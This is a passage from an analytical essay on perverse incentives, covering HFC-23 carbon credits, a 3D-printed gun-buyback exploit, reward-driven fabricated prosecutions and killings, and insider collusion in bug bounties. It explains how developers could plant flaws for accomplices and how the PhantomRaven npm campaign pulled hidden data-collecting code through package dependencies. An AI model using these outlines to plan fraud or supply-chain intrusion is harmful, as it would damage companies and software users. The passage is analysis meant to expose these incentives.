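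*Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) had already banned the credits from the European Union's carbon market from January 2013, with a few months' grace for earlier reductions. One reason the European Commission gave was that the high returns encouraged factories to make as much HCFC-22 as the crediting rules allowed. The EIA reported in *China threatens massive venting of super greenhouse gases* (2010) that an official at China's CDM fund accused rich countries of demanding cuts without offering aid. Ending the payments also carried a risk, similar to releasing caged rats, that factories would stop burning the gas. Munnings and colleagues cite an estimate that factories leaving the scheme could then emit the equivalent of 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

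In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a comment on Schneider's article, Calel (2011) argued that this risk undermines any threat to withhold credits. Suppose a factory would produce only if it expected credits. The board would prefer it not to produce, but once it is running, refusing the credits would release the gas into the air, so the board grants them. The owner can foresee this and starts production. Calel thought the board needed a way to commit itself to refusing, and that otherwise a fund should pay for the destruction directly. A software company has a similar problem with a planted flaw, because once the flaw exists, the company would rather buy the report than leave the flaw unfixed.

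The board did keep refusing credits to new production lines, even though the panel estimated that they could be emitting the equivalent of about 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The rule stopped people from building factories for the credits, but it also left the new lines' waste gas unburned and gave owners a reason to keep old factories running.

### Inflating the baseline

A limit based on past output gives people a reason to raise their output before the limit takes effect. Munnings and colleagues note that the HFC-23 programme became public in 2003, but the records that determined each factory's limits ran to the end of 2004. Managers had a year or more in which extra production could raise their factory's limit.

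Output was easier to inflate than the waste ratio. Suppose a factory made 8,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 in 2002 and 9,000 in 2003, then raised production to 12,000 in 2004, when it would otherwise have made 9,000 again. Because the rule used the highest year, the factory's limit rises by 3,000 tonnes. With 3% waste and credits at $7, the increase is worth up to $52 million over seven years before tax, provided the factory keeps producing at the higher level. If the rule had used the average, the limit would have risen by only 1,000 tonnes. For the waste ratio the rule used the lowest year, so a factory that had run cleanly in 2002 gained nothing by raising its ratio in 2004.

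Munnings and colleagues estimate that inflated baselines added about 3,400 tonnes of HFC-23 to the credits, or 8% of the total, averaged across their three projections. That may be too high, because some of what they count as inflation may have been ordinary growth. They assume that HCFC-22 output across all developing countries would have grown by about 26,000 tonnes a year, but they also cite data showing growth of nearly 50,000 tonnes a year in China alone.

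They recommend either waiting to announce a scheme until people can no longer change the records it will use, or setting one standard baseline for everyone. The 1% ceiling is a standard baseline, so a factory's own history can't raise it. Limits based on past output can also become too loose. In 2007, countries agreed to phase out HCFC-22 as a refrigerant sooner because it damages the ozone layer. If demand fell below the old output limits, the credits would pay factories to make gas that nobody wanted.

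### Guns made for a buyback

A limit based on past output needs a known seller with production records. Gun buybacks, in which the authorities pay people to hand in firearms, usually have neither. On 27 August 2022, a man using a pseudonym travelled from West Virginia to a buyback in Utica, New York, with 60 auto sears he had made on a 3D printer. These small parts can make a gun fully automatic. The rules entitled him to $350 for each, including a $100 premium, so he left with $21,000 in gift cards, according to the Associated Press' *Seller exploits gun buyback loophole with help of 3D printer* (2022). He said he wanted to show that buybacks are futile when people can print weapons.

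Brooklyn Eagle's *Seller exploits gun-buyback loophole with help of 3D printer* (2022) reports that the event took in 296 firearms, including 177 "ghost guns" (homemade or untraceable weapons). If the police counted the sears among the ghost guns, one man supplied a third of them. He was making a political point and publicised what he had done, but a seller who only wanted the money would have kept quiet. The case therefore shows how easy planting was, but not how many people do it.

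New York's attorney general responded by letting staff decide what each item was worth and requiring that any printed gun be able to fire more than once, according to an Associated Press report quoted by Bearing Arms (2022), a gun-rights site. Staff can now refuse to pay $350 for a part that costs a few dollars to print, although someone could still print a gun that fires twice. *Man Gets $21,000 for 3D Printed Guns in NY* reports that Houston paid a man $3,000 for printed guns in July 2022, then excluded all privately made guns from its next buyback, in October. Houston's rule is harder to get around, but it also turns away people who have homemade guns and only want to get rid of them.

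## Criminal cases manufactured for rewards and quotas

When a government rewards people for catching offenders, someone can be jailed or killed because of a false claim. Governments have offered these rewards in two ways. Under a reward per case, each conviction, arrest or kill earns a set amount. Under a quota, officers must produce a certain number of cases. Officers who meet the quota can expect promotion or leave, while those who miss it risk a bad posting or a stalled career.

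*The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of both rewards and quotas. A Philippine police officer told Amnesty International that units in the country's drug war received 8,000 to 15,000 pesos ($161 to $302) per person for "encounters" with suspects, and nothing for arrests. In Vietnam, many senior American officers set their units "production quotas" for enemy dead, and a high body count was crucial for promotion.

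### How a quota differs from a reward

A quota can produce false cases even if nobody receives any cash. Suppose an officer is one case short, and missing the quota would cost *L* in future pay. If *c* is now the cost of inventing a case, and an officer who gets caught loses *L* as well as paying the penalty *F*, the earlier condition for planting to beat doing nothing applies here too, with *L* in place of the reward *b*:

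*L* − *c* > *d*(*L* + *F*).

An officer who stands to lose 1,000 has the same reason to cheat as one who stands to gain 1,000.

Quotas and per-case rewards tempt different officers. Suppose the quota is 20 cases a month and an officer who misses it loses 1,000. An officer with 20 real cases gains nothing by inventing another. One with 18 needs two more, so each invented case is worth 500. One with only 5 would have to invent 15, worth about 67 each, and may give up. A reward of 50 per case gives all three the same incentive to invent each additional case. Under a quota, false cases should therefore bunch at the target, much as the chemical factories stopped at their output limits. If superiors instead rank officers against each other, there is no fixed total at which an officer can stop.

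Quotas are also harder than per-case rewards on honest officers when crime falls. An officer in a quiet district who is offered a reward per case earns no bonus but keeps their salary, while one with a quota is punished for missing it.

### London's thief-takers

In 1692 the English Parliament offered £40 to anyone who caught a highway robber and secured a conviction. Later laws extended the reward to coiners and burglars, and from 1720 royal proclamations at times added another £100 for robberies in and around London. The city had no professional police force, and victims normally had to bring prosecutions themselves. The £40 reward was more than a labourer earned in a year, enough to support a trade of thief-takers, private individuals who caught offenders for money. The most famous, Jonathan Wild, ran a gang of thieves while handing his rivals over to the courts, until the authorities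 hanged him in 1725.

Stephen McDaniel's gang went further and arranged the crimes. In 1754 one of its members, Thomas Blee, persuaded two poor young men, Peter Kelly and John Ellis, to join him in a robbery near Deptford, then in Kent. The victim, James Salmon, also belonged to the gang and knew they were coming. Blee got away, other members had Kelly and Ellis arrested, and a jury at Maidstone convicted them both. The two convictions were worth £80 in rewards. But Joseph Cox, a local high constable, had caught Blee, who confessed. After the verdict, Cox had the rest of the gang arrested.

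The courts had trouble deciding what crime the gang had committed. Prosecutors first charged its members as accessories to robbery. The judges ruled that no robbery had taken place, because Salmon had agreed to be robbed. A jury then convicted four of them of conspiracy, and the court sentenced them to the pillory and seven years in prison. A crowd killed one of them in the pillory. Another jury found McDaniel and two others guilty of murdering Joshua Kidden, whom the state had hanged earlier in 1754 for a robbery that never happened. The attorney general declined to argue that perjury leading to an execution was legally murder, and the court never passed sentence on that charge.

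Kidden's case was a fabricated report. The Deptford robbery was closer to planting, because Kelly and Ellis did take Salmon's belongings. Most of the evidence against them was true, but the witnesses hid that they themselves had planned the robbery.

Kelly and Ellis had every reason to fight the charge but still lost, although Landes and Posner expected such resistance from defendants to limit these abuses. Trials for serious crimes often took less than half an hour, few poor defendants had a lawyer, and until 1836 defense lawyers in felony cases could not address the jury. The gang was exposed only when an accomplice confessed.

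Parliament kept the £40 reward for more than sixty years after that. In 1816 a new scandal broke over what the public called "blood money". George Vaughan, a member of the Bow Street patrol, had helped to lure young men into burglary to share the rewards for their conviction. Other men had hired poor Irish labourers to make counterfeit coins and then had them arrested. Officers who left a petty thief alone until he committed a crime that paid the full reward said that he did not yet "weigh forty".

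In 1818 Parliament abolished the fixed rewards. Judges could still order payments to people who had helped catch an offender, but the judge set the amount, which was meant to cover their expenses and trouble. A gang planning a staged robbery could no longer count on £40 a head. Honest witnesses also became more credible, because jurors no longer had to suspect them of lying for a share of the money.

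Nobody counted staged crimes before or after the 1818 reform, so its effect is unknown. Victims and businesses kept offering private rewards. From 1829 London also had a salaried police force, which would have left less work for thief-takers even without the reform.

### Colombia's "false positives"

Colombia's army used both rewards and quotas. Álvaro Uribe became president in August 2002 on a promise to fight the country's left-wing guerrillas, and the army began rewarding soldiers for combat kills. Soldiers across the country abducted civilians or lured them to remote places, killed them, put weapons on the bodies and reported them as guerrillas killed in action. The victims became known as "false positives". In February 2021 Colombia's peace tribunal, the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, said soldiers had killed at least 6,402 people this way between 2002 and 2008.

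A secret army directive of November 2005 set payments for killing or capturing guerrillas and for seizing weapons. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the money was in principle for outside informants, but the directive did not explicitly exclude soldiers, and some collected it. The directive allowed at most 15 rewards for top leaders but set no limit for ordinary fighters. Soldiers did not need a superior to authorise an operation in advance, and they could justify a killing with intelligence produced afterwards.

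Other rewards were informal. One soldier told Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, that a kill earned his unit 15 days' leave, and that soldiers tried to "earn" it before important holidays. In one brigade, a colonel who confessed to 57 false positives said a commander set killing goals and wanted to top the army's rankings. Men who missed their quota were forced out or moved elsewhere. After a general took over the brigade and began investigating, its reported kills fell from 181 a year to 60.

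Acemoglu and colleagues used data from 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010 to test whether these incentives explain the killings. Their counts came from a Jesuit research centre in Bogotá, which collects reports from the press, local organisations and the clergy. Incidents in which soldiers killed civilians and passed them off as guerrillas averaged 0.010 per municipality a year before 2003, 0.132 from 2003 to 2008, and 0.007 afterwards. Incidents in which government forces killed real guerrillas or paramilitaries hardly changed when the incentives began, going from 0.41 to 0.44.

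The thirteenfold rise suggests that the incentives mattered, but much else changed in Colombia's war in those years, so Acemoglu and colleagues tested whether killings rose more where the incentives should have had most effect. They compared places by the rank of the officers in command and the quality of the local courts. The army had grown from about 160,000 soldiers to 430,000 and was short of generals, so it put colonels in charge of brigades. Colonels had more to gain from a high count, because promotion to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career. The researchers measured court quality by the share of complaints against public officials between 1995 and 1999 that concerned judicial staff.

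In simplified form, they estimated

ln(1 + *false cases*) = *β*₁(*incentive years* × *share of colonels*) + *β*₂(*incentive years* × *court weakness*) + *municipality effects* + *year effects* + *controls*.

The municipality effects remove lasting differences between places, and the year effects remove changes that affected the whole country. A positive *β*₁ means that false cases rose more during the incentive years in places where colonels commanded a larger share of the brigades. The estimate of *β*₁ is 0.032 (standard error 0.016), and the estimate of *β*₂ is 0.159 (standard error 0.039). Neither group of places had followed a different trend in the year before the incentives began, and both differences disappeared in 2009, after the incentives ended.

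To show how large these effects are, they calculated what would have happened with the incentives still in place but with different commanders or better courts:

| Change | Incidents with civilians passed off as guerrillas | Incidents with real fighters killed |
|---|---|---|
| Generals command every brigade | −6.9% | −1.9% |
| Courts everywhere as good as the best | −10.1% | +1.0% |

The second row helps to rule out the possibility that the civilians died by accident in heavier fighting. If they had, the places with more dead civilians should also have had more dead guerrillas. But places with weak courts had more false cases and no more real ones.

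Neither change would have prevented most of the killings. The national rise was far larger, and the year effects absorb it, so the study can't be used to estimate how many people would have lived if the army had never introduced the incentives. The result for colonels is also fragile, because it shrinks and loses statistical significance in one version of the analysis that allows each municipality its own trend, and because colonels commanded fewer than 1% of brigades in 2003 and 2004. The result for courts barely changes in the same test. Acemoglu and colleagues present neither estimate as proof of causation.

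Their data also omit most of the victims, with only 1,181 deaths for 2000 to 2010, less than a fifth of the tribunal's figure for a shorter period. If the researchers were least likely to receive reports from places with the worst courts, the true effect of weak courts is probably larger than they estimated.

Colombian soldiers could do this for so long because they produced both the body and the evidence that it belonged to a guerrilla. Some of that evidence was crude. Investigators found one victim with boots on the wrong feet, and tests showed that a gun placed in a dead man's hand had not been fired. The economist Canice Prendergast, whom Acemoglu and colleagues quote, advises against performance pay when the same person diagnoses a problem and cures it, as the soldiers did when they decided who was a guerrilla and then collected the reward for the killing.

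Soldiers had a reason to kill civilians rather than capture them, because a captive could have contradicted the soldiers' account and might have convinced a judge of their innocence. Soldiers also tended to pick people on the margins of society, such as petty criminals, homeless people and people with mental illnesses, whose relatives had little power to demand an inquiry. Alston cited estimates that as many as 98.5% of alleged killings by the security forces went unpunished. If the chance of punishment was 1.5%, the penalty would have needed to be about 66 times as large as the reward to deter a soldier who cared only about personal gain.

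Commanders were poorly suited to stop the practice because they benefited from the number of reported kills. Some officers also tried to corrupt or obstruct the courts. Acemoglu and colleagues found that complaints about judicial staff rose as a share of all complaints in places where colonels commanded more brigades. This evidence is weaker because those places already differed from others in 2002, although the difference disappears when outliers are removed. Guerrilla attacks did not fall faster in the places with the strongest incentives, so the extra reported kills brought no visible gain in security.

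The incentives ended after the press reported in 2008 that soldiers had abducted and murdered 22 men from Soacha, a town near Bogotá. The government amended the 2005 directive, dismissed senior officers and set up a special unit of prosecutors. False cases fell below their earlier level within about a year, even though colonels were commanding more brigades than ever. The money, the scrutiny and the threat of prosecution all changed at about the same time, so nobody can tell which contributed most to the drop. Prosecution was slow. By early 2014, 4,262 members of the armed forces were under investigation, including about 400 officers.

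### Connecticut's mismatched tickets

Colombia's official count concealed thousands of murders, whereas investigators in Connecticut risked overstating wrongdoing by treating what may have been mostly bad record-keeping as fraud.

In 2018 the Connecticut State Police discovered that four troopers had made up hundreds of traffic tickets. According to CT Mirror, they wanted better assignments, pay increases, promotions and specialty vehicles. They weren't paid per ticket, but a high count made them look productive. Officials said no driver received a fake ticket, so no driver could dispute one. The force suspended one trooper for ten days and another for two days, and the other two retired. The public didn't learn about the fraud until Hearst Connecticut Media, a newspaper group, reported it.

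Researchers who monitor racial profiling for Connecticut then looked for more false records. Troopers have to report the race and ethnicity of the drivers they stop, and each ticket they report should also appear in the court system. The researchers compared the two sets of records for more than 800,000 infractions reported by 1,301 troopers between 2014 and 2021. In June 2023 they said they had a "high level of confidence" that at least 25,966 records were false, and put the possible total at 58,553, according to iNFOnews' *Connecticut troopers falsified data on traffic stops reported to racial profiling board*. They found significant discrepancies for 311 troopers and narrowed the list to the 130 with the worst discrepancies.

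The governor appointed Deirdre Daly, a former federal prosecutor, to find out how much of this was deliberate. In February 2024 her team concluded that 74 of the 81 listed officers still serving had probably not falsified anything on purpose. The other seven (six troopers and a constable) may have. News 12 Connecticut's *‘Witch hunt.’ Investigation clears most state troopers of writing false tickets* lists Daly's explanations for most of the mismatches, including careless data entry, poor training, faulty equipment and mistakes by dispatchers. Some tickets were for non-moving violations or were issued under town rules, and those never go into the court database. One of the seven may have recorded verbal warnings as tickets to appear more active.

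With this many records, even a low error rate can produce an alarming number of mismatches. If ordinary mistakes had kept 3% of 800,000 genuine tickets from matching, they would have produced 24,000 mismatches, nearly as many as the researchers' lower figure. The hundreds of tickets the four troopers invented would have been a small part of the total.

Errors also tend to produce missing tickets as well as surplus ones, whereas a trooper who wants credit only adds tickets. The researchers found tickets in the court system that were missing from the profiling database. A former trooper who had become the police union's lawyer had 224 of them, and blamed an old patrol car without electronic reporting equipment. The missing tickets show that the records were unreliable enough to produce many mismatches without fraud, but they don't prove that the surplus tickets were mistakes, since a trooper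 could leave tickets out deliberately to hide whom they were stopping.

Daly's findings do not establish how many tickets were invented, either. Her team relied on the state police's own work to reconcile the records, and the figure of 74 out of 81 leaves out officers who had retired. It also counts officers rather than tickets, so a few officers could account for a large share of the false records. Her team also did not examine whether troopers had left stops out on purpose. The ACLU of Connecticut wrote in *New Report on False State Police Ticket Records Raises Questions and Concerns* (2024) that a careful reading had only reinforced its concerns. Ken Barone, one of the researchers, stood by the audit and pointed out that it had never tried to establish intent.

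An unmatched record is best treated as a reason to investigate the ticket, for example by checking it against the dispatcher's log, before accusing the officer who wrote it. Honest officers have good reason to fear investigators who treat every anomaly as fraud. The union complained that the audit had done "irreparable harm" to troopers.

Yet Daly also found that police leaders had responded poorly to the first four cases in 2018 and had ignored signs of wider problems with the data. Their own officers were producing the figures, and nobody outside the force was complaining. Leaders did not check the figures until journalists and outside researchers made them.

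State prosecutors brought no charges, as Insurance Journal's *No State Charges for Connecticut Troopers Cited in False Ticket Data Probe* (2024) reported, and federal investigators closed their case without charges later that year, according to CT Mirror. The reforms include better training, closer review of the data troopers submit, mandatory electronic ticketing and a data scientist in the commissioner's office, according to a State of Connecticut press release (2024). It will be hard to tell how much these measures achieve, because mismatches peaked in 2014 and were already declining before the audit came out.

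## Collusion between software developers and bug hunters

In a bug bounty program, an outsider reports a flaw, and someone working for the company checks it before paying. In Colombia, by contrast, the soldiers who killed someone also decided whether the victim counted as a guerrilla. The company's check works well against fabricated reports. But if a developer leaves a flaw in the code for a friend to report, the report will pass, because the flaw is real.

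### From report to payment

In 1995 Netscape, an early browser company, offered cash and merchandise to people who reported security bugs in a test version of Navigator 2.0. *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money* (Fisher, 2021) traces the modern bug bounty to that offer and to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which in 2004 began paying $500 for critical flaws. By 2021 a single reward from a public programme could reach six figures, and some hunters made a living from bounties.

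A company that runs a bounty lists the products people may test and the rewards it offers. A hunter who finds a flaw sends in a description and the steps to reproduce the attack. A reviewer then triages the report by deciding whether the flaw is real, new and serious. Aaron Portnoy began doing this in 2006 at the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from hunters and passes them on to the software's makers. According to Fisher, Portnoy had to install the software, find the root cause, confirm that an attacker could exploit the flaw and suggest a payment. None of these steps requires a reviewer to ask who wrote the faulty code.

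Many companies run their bounties through a platform such as HackerOne, whose staff can triage the reports. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) cites a 2017 finding that less than a quarter of submissions to the major platforms were valid, and that was before AI tools made it easy to write reports in bulk.

People other than hunters can also cheat. A company can reject a valid report and quietly fix the flaw anyway. Reviewers can pass off flaws that are worth money as their own discoveries after reading about them in reports. Developers can supply hunters with flaws to report.

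A developer looking for an accomplice would probably find plenty of hunters who could use the money. *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, describes a market in which a small group submits the best reports and takes most of the rewards, while everyone else competes for the little that is left. For most hunters, honest search pays badly, and it pays less as a programme ages. Gersbach and colleagues cite an estimate that the chance of finding a bug falls in proportion to 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch, so the chance in week 32 would be a quarter of that in week 1.

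### What the developer risks

Suppose a developer writing the page where customers view their invoices leaves out the check that an invoice belongs to the person requesting it. Once the page is live, anyone can read other people's invoices by changing a number in the web address. A friend of the developer reports the flaw, the company pays a reward, and the friend splits it with the developer. The company may also ask the same developer to fix the flaw.

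The earlier condition for planting to beat doing nothing applies here, with two changes. The developer gets only a share of the reward, and the penalty *F* now includes a lost job and possibly a criminal case. Leaving out one line costs almost nothing, so *c* is close to zero. If the developer's share is *k*, planting pays when

*k* > *d*(*k* + *F*).

Say that dismissal costs the developer $100,000 in lost pay, and that dismissal plus prosecution costs the equivalent of $400,000. With an even split, these are the tracing probabilities above which planting stops paying:

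| Reward | Developer's share | Dismissal only | Dismissal and prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $500 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| $10,000 | $5,000 | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| $200,000 | $100,000 | 50% | 20% |

An ordinary bounty gives a well-paid developer little reason to plant a flaw, because even a 1% chance of losing the job outweighs a share of $500. With a $200,000 reward, however, a company would have to trace between a fifth and a half of planted flaws to deter the same developer. The last column probably overstates the risk, because a prosecutor would have to prove that the developer left out the line on purpose.

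The penalty also varies much more between developers than the reward does. A bounty pays the same wherever the hunter lives, but a contractor whose job ends next month, or a volunteer on an open-source project, has little pay to lose. If a developer would lose only $10,000 by being caught, planting a flaw for a $5,000 share is worthwhile unless the company traces at least a third of planted flaws.

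A developer who has an accomplice report a bug keeps their own name off the report, but has to hide the payment between them and risks the accomplice demanding a bigger share or confessing. Thomas Blee's confession brought down McDaniel's gang of thief-takers in 1754. A developer who needs only one accomplice is less exposed to this risk than a gang is.

### Minivans and black markets

Programmers joked about creating bugs to collect rewards before most companies had bug bounties. In a 1995 *Dilbert* comic strip, the boss announces a $10 bonus for every bug fixed, and an engineer called Wally goes off to write enough bugs to buy a minivan. In December 1998, blair, a member of a mailing list for users of IBM's midrange computers, recalled the strip after another member described a real consulting firm. The firm had introduced a year-end bonus based partly on documenting and fixing bugs in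 its own programs, and the number rose about tenfold the next year. Staff may have planted some of these bugs, but the bonus also rewarded documentation, so they may just have started recording bugs that they used to fix without telling anyone.

The best-known version of the story is Alex Papadimoulis's column *The Defect Black Market* (Visual Studio Magazine, 2008). A transport company in California offered $10 to the tester who found a bug and another $10 to the programmer who fixed it. On the first day people earned an extra $30 to $40 each. By the fourth day they were running out of bugs, so developers and testers paired off over lunch, and average earnings jumped to $120. One tester showed a developer called Damon how two small errors in the address-checking code would make fourteen tests fail, worth $140 to each of them. Damon was still hesitating when the company cancelled the bonus.

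The magazine paid readers $100 for tales like this, and nobody seems to have checked it. The details don't quite fit together, since Damon decides to cheat on the sixth day of a market that supposedly lasted five. Still, the story shows how quickly planted bugs could take over once real ones became scarce. The fraud it describes is also easier than the bounty scheme, because the company paid developers openly and they didn't need to collect a secret share from anyone.

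*Yet another experiment in motivating people to find and fix bugs* (Chen, 2009) describes a bonus that removes the reason to collude. Raymond Chen, a Windows developer at Microsoft, paid testers with his own money for each bug they found in his code that he then fixed. Because the developer pays the reward, a developer and tester who planted a bug would only be moving money between themselves. The developer gains a reason to dismiss real bugs as invalid, but Chen's testers could see his decisions and reopen the reports. Chen paid a few dozen rewards on one small project, so the experiment is weak evidence of how strangers would behave with larger sums.

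In 2011 Stephen Dubner, co-author of *Freakonomics*, compared bug bounties to rat farming in a speech at a security conference. *How Bug Bounties Are Like Rat Farming* (Gunkerty Jeb, 2011), a summary of the speech posted to the technology site Slashdot, described researchers "breeding bugs in the lab". Readers objected that hunters can't put bugs into someone else's product. One said the comparison would work only if developers inside a company introduced bugs for outsiders to find and then split the profit with them, and doubted that this could go on for long. Another said there was no evidence of anyone doing it.

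Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2009), in *A Market-Based Approach to Software Evolution*, note that Mozilla's bug bounty excluded anyone who had written or reviewed the faulty code. The rule was meant to stop developers from profiting from their own bugs, but a developer's friend could still claim the bounty.

### No proven case

There seems to be no publicly proven case of a developer planting a flaw and collecting a bug bounty for it through an accomplice. The fraud is plausible, and people have worried about it for decades, but the closest thing to evidence is office anecdotes.

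Cases would be hard to find even if they existed. Hanoi's officials could see that a rat had lost its tail, and Colombian investigators could see boots on the wrong feet. A missing line of code looks the same whether the developer forgot it or deliberately left it out, and developers often forget lines. Investigators could look for a hunter whose finds keep leading back to one developer, but hunters specialise, which makes this pattern weaker evidence. If a company has 200 developers who make mistakes equally often, the chance that three flaws from the same hunter all trace to one developer by accident is 1 in 40,000. If the hunter tests only the payment system, and five of those developers wrote it, the chance is 1 in 25, which is far too high to justify accusing anyone. A company that did catch someone might also dismiss them quietly to avoid telling its customers that an employee had sabotaged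 the product.

The lack of known cases therefore puts only a loose limit on how common the fraud is. If each scheme had a 1% chance of becoming public, a hundred schemes would all stay hidden more than a third of the time. If the chance were 5%, they would all stay hidden less than 1% of the time. Thousands of schemes with none discovered seem unlikely on either assumption, especially since accomplices fall out.

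### The HackerOne insider

The nearest documented insider case involves a reviewer. On 22 June 2022 a HackerOne customer complained about messages from someone using the handle "rzlr", who had contacted it outside the platform to report a flaw. The customer called the messages "intimidating and suspicious", according to TechTarget's *HackerOne incident raises concerns for insider threats*. It already knew about the same flaw from an earlier report. Hunters often find the same flaw independently, but the customer doubted that this had happened here, according to The Stack.

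HackerOne found that one of its employees was behind the messages. The employee had been triaging reports since 4 April and had copied some of them to claim additional bounties from the same customers. They had contacted seven customers. According to The Hacker News (2022), the company identified the employee and cut off their access in under 24 hours. Its investigators compared internal logs with the reports, then traced a bounty payment to an account that benefited the employee. Hackread adds that network traffic connected the employee's real account to a fake one on the platform. HackerOne fired the employee on 30 June. Malwarebytes' *HackerOne insider fired for trying to claim other people’s bounties* (2022) reports that no attacker was believed to have used the flaws and that the original hunters' rewards were unaffected.

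The employee submitted real flaws that someone else had already reported, so the fraud could make customers pay twice but added no new flaws. The case does show that a person with privileged access tried to collect bounties under a false outside identity, as a dishonest developer would need to do.

The speed of HackerOne's investigation is only partly reassuring, because the tracing probability is the chance that anyone becomes suspicious multiplied by the chance that an investigation then finds the culprit. HackerOne did very well on the second part, but the customer became suspicious only because the employee sent threatening messages about a flaw the customer had already heard of. A polite report of a new flaw from a developer's friend would have had neither feature.

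### PhantomRaven

An outsider can also create something to report. In August 2025 someone began uploading packages to npm, the public registry from which JavaScript programmers download code, under names that programmers might expect real tools to have. Each package contained only a harmless "Hello, world" script, but its list of requirements included a web address. When a programmer installed the package, npm fetched a second program from that address and ran it. Many security scanners missed the second program because it was never on npm.

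Koi Security found 126 of the packages that October, when they had more than 86,000 downloads, and named the campaign PhantomRaven. In *The Return of PhantomRaven*, Misal and Raj (2026) of Endor Labs, a software security company, traced another 88 packages that the same person had uploaded from more than 50 throwaway accounts between November 2025 and February 2026. They recovered the hidden program and found that it collected email addresses, details of the computer and its internet address, and settings that showed how the victim's company built and released its software.

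The uploader contacted Endor Labs in March 2026, after its report came out, and denied any malicious intent. The uploader said the data was meant to prove to companies that they were vulnerable to this kind of attack, in support of responsible disclosure or possible bug bounty reports. By then the uploader had replaced one of the hidden programs with a harmless script. Endor softened its wording and noted that the program didn't appear to have taken any passwords or other secrets. But Endor had already explained that it considered the packages malware because they collected far more data than a simple test needed, nothing in them mentioned research, and the uploader could change the hidden code at any time and kept switching accounts.

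*Claimed Bug Bounty Hunter Likely Used LLM to Build PhantomRaven npm Stealer* (The Hacker News, 2026) summarises an analysis that the security firm CrowdStrike published in September 2026. CrowdStrike described the operator of PhantomRaven as financially motivated and active since November 2022. The operator claimed to be a bug bounty hunter who had collected rewards from at least nine organisations in technology, retail and hospitality. CrowdStrike had not seen the stolen data for sale on sites where criminals trade such information, and concluded that the operator probably used it only to find bounty opportunities. It thought the operator had compromised companies' systems and then used the compromises as leverage to claim rewards.

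CrowdStrike and the uploader disagree about whether PhantomRaven was research or crime, but they largely agree that one of its purposes was to earn bounties. It is unclear how much money it brought in. The list of nine organisations comes from the operator's own boast, and some of them may have paid for unrelated reports in the three years before the campaign began.

Whether this counts as planting depends on what the companies paid for. If a company lets its staff install unchecked packages from the internet, that weakness existed before PhantomRaven, and reporting it is honest even if the hunter found it recklessly. But the computer was compromised only because the hunter published the package. A company that pays extra for proof of a successful break-in gives hunters a reason to break in. Doing so is also getting easier. CrowdStrike was highly confident that a language model had written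 the hidden program, based on its wordy comments, leftover placeholder code and statistical patterns in the text.

### Can vulnerabilities be bred?

Brodt (2021), a research director at Deutsche Telekom's laboratories in Israel, argued in *Bug Bounties and the Cobra Effect* that, unlike cobras, "vulnerabilities cannot be 'bred'". Brodt took the story of cobra breeding in Delhi as fact but thought hunters could in theory clear out all the existing software flaws.

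The claim is roughly right for an outsider testing a company's private code, who can find flaws but cannot add them. It is wrong for the company's developers, who can easily create flaws. Open-source projects fall in between, because a stranger can submit code but someone has to accept it. PhantomRaven shows that an outsider can also get a company's staff to install something harmful without touching the company's own code.

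Brodt worried mainly that bounties let vendors neglect preventing flaws. Training developers, testing code and delaying releases cost more than shipping early and letting freelancers find the flaws afterwards. If vendors do neglect prevention, bounties increase the number of flaws even if every bug hunter is honest.

Suppose, for example, that preventing a flaw costs a vendor $3,000, and an attack on an unprevented flaw costs it $50,000. Without a bounty, attackers exploit 10% of flaws, so each flaw costs the vendor $5,000 on average, and prevention is worthwhile. With a bounty of $1,000, hunters report 98% of flaws first and attackers exploit the other 2%. Each flaw now costs about $2,000, which is less than prevention, so the vendor stops preventing them. If the bounty is $2,500, each flaw costs about $3,450 and prevention is worthwhile again. Higher rewards therefore weaken the effect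 that worried Brodt, but they also make it more tempting for developers to plant flaws.

Brodt offered no data, and the direct evidence is thin. Bacon and colleagues cite related research that found firms release software sooner and with more bugs when they can patch it later. Bounties make later patching more effective, so they could plausibly have the same effect. But a vendor without a bounty doesn't necessarily invest in prevention, and may just hear about fewer of its flaws. Brodt's remedy is to protect companies from lawsuits only if they train their developers, follow secure coding standards and fix reported flaws on time.

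### Bugs that the organiser adds

Some economists recommend adding bugs on purpose. *Decentralized Attack Search and the Design of Bug Bounty Schemes* outlines a model by Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan in which hunters compete for a prize and each knows their own cost of searching. Inviting more hunters doesn't guarantee that anyone finds the flaw, and can even make finding it less likely. An organiser can improve the odds by inserting another bug and offering a reward for finding that too.

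Gersbach and colleagues worked out the details in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*. Suppose a real flaw exists with probability *m* and carries a reward *b*, and a hunter who searches has a chance *w* of finding it, if it exists, and winning the reward. The organiser adds an artificial bug with a reward *a*, which the hunter has a chance *x* of winning. The hunter searches if the cost of doing so is below

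*bmw* + *ax*.

An artificial bug certainly exists, and the organiser can make it easy to find, so *x* can be much larger than *mw*. Moving some of the budget from *b* to *a* then persuades more people to search, and some of them find the real flaw. One artificial bug is enough, because it only serves to attract hunters and the easiest bug does that best. An artificial bug helps most when the budget is small and the organiser badly wants to find real flaws.

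In one example, two hunters look for a flaw that has a 50% chance of existing, and each has a 50% chance of finding it if it exists and they search. With a small budget and no artificial bug, each hunter has a 12% chance of searching. Adding an artificial bug can increase that to 22%, which raises the chance that someone finds the real flaw, if it exists, from 12% to 21%.

The example depends on hunters searching for all bugs at once with a single fixed effort. In practice, a hunter might find the easy artificial bug and stop looking. The model also leaves out insiders. Whoever inserts the artificial bug knows where it is and can tell a friend, so the two wouldn't need to plant a bug of their own. But fewer people would know about the artificial bug than about an ordinary piece of code, so a leak should be easier to trace.

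The organiser also has to prove that it inserted the bug before the search began. Otherwise it could call a real flaw artificial and pay the lower reward. Gersbach and colleagues suggest a cryptographic commitment, in which the organiser publishes a string of characters that reveals nothing about the bug at first but later lets everyone check that the organiser hasn't changed its claim about which bug it inserted. A notary could do the same job.

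Artificial bugs might help to expose collusion, though Gersbach and colleagues don't propose this. They suggest using them to measure how thoroughly hunters have searched a system. A hunter who reports an obscure flaw but has missed several easy artificial bugs nearby may have had inside information. That would be a reason to look at who wrote the code, but some honest hunters are lucky or know one kind of flaw very well.

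## Flaws left in place, reported late or split into several

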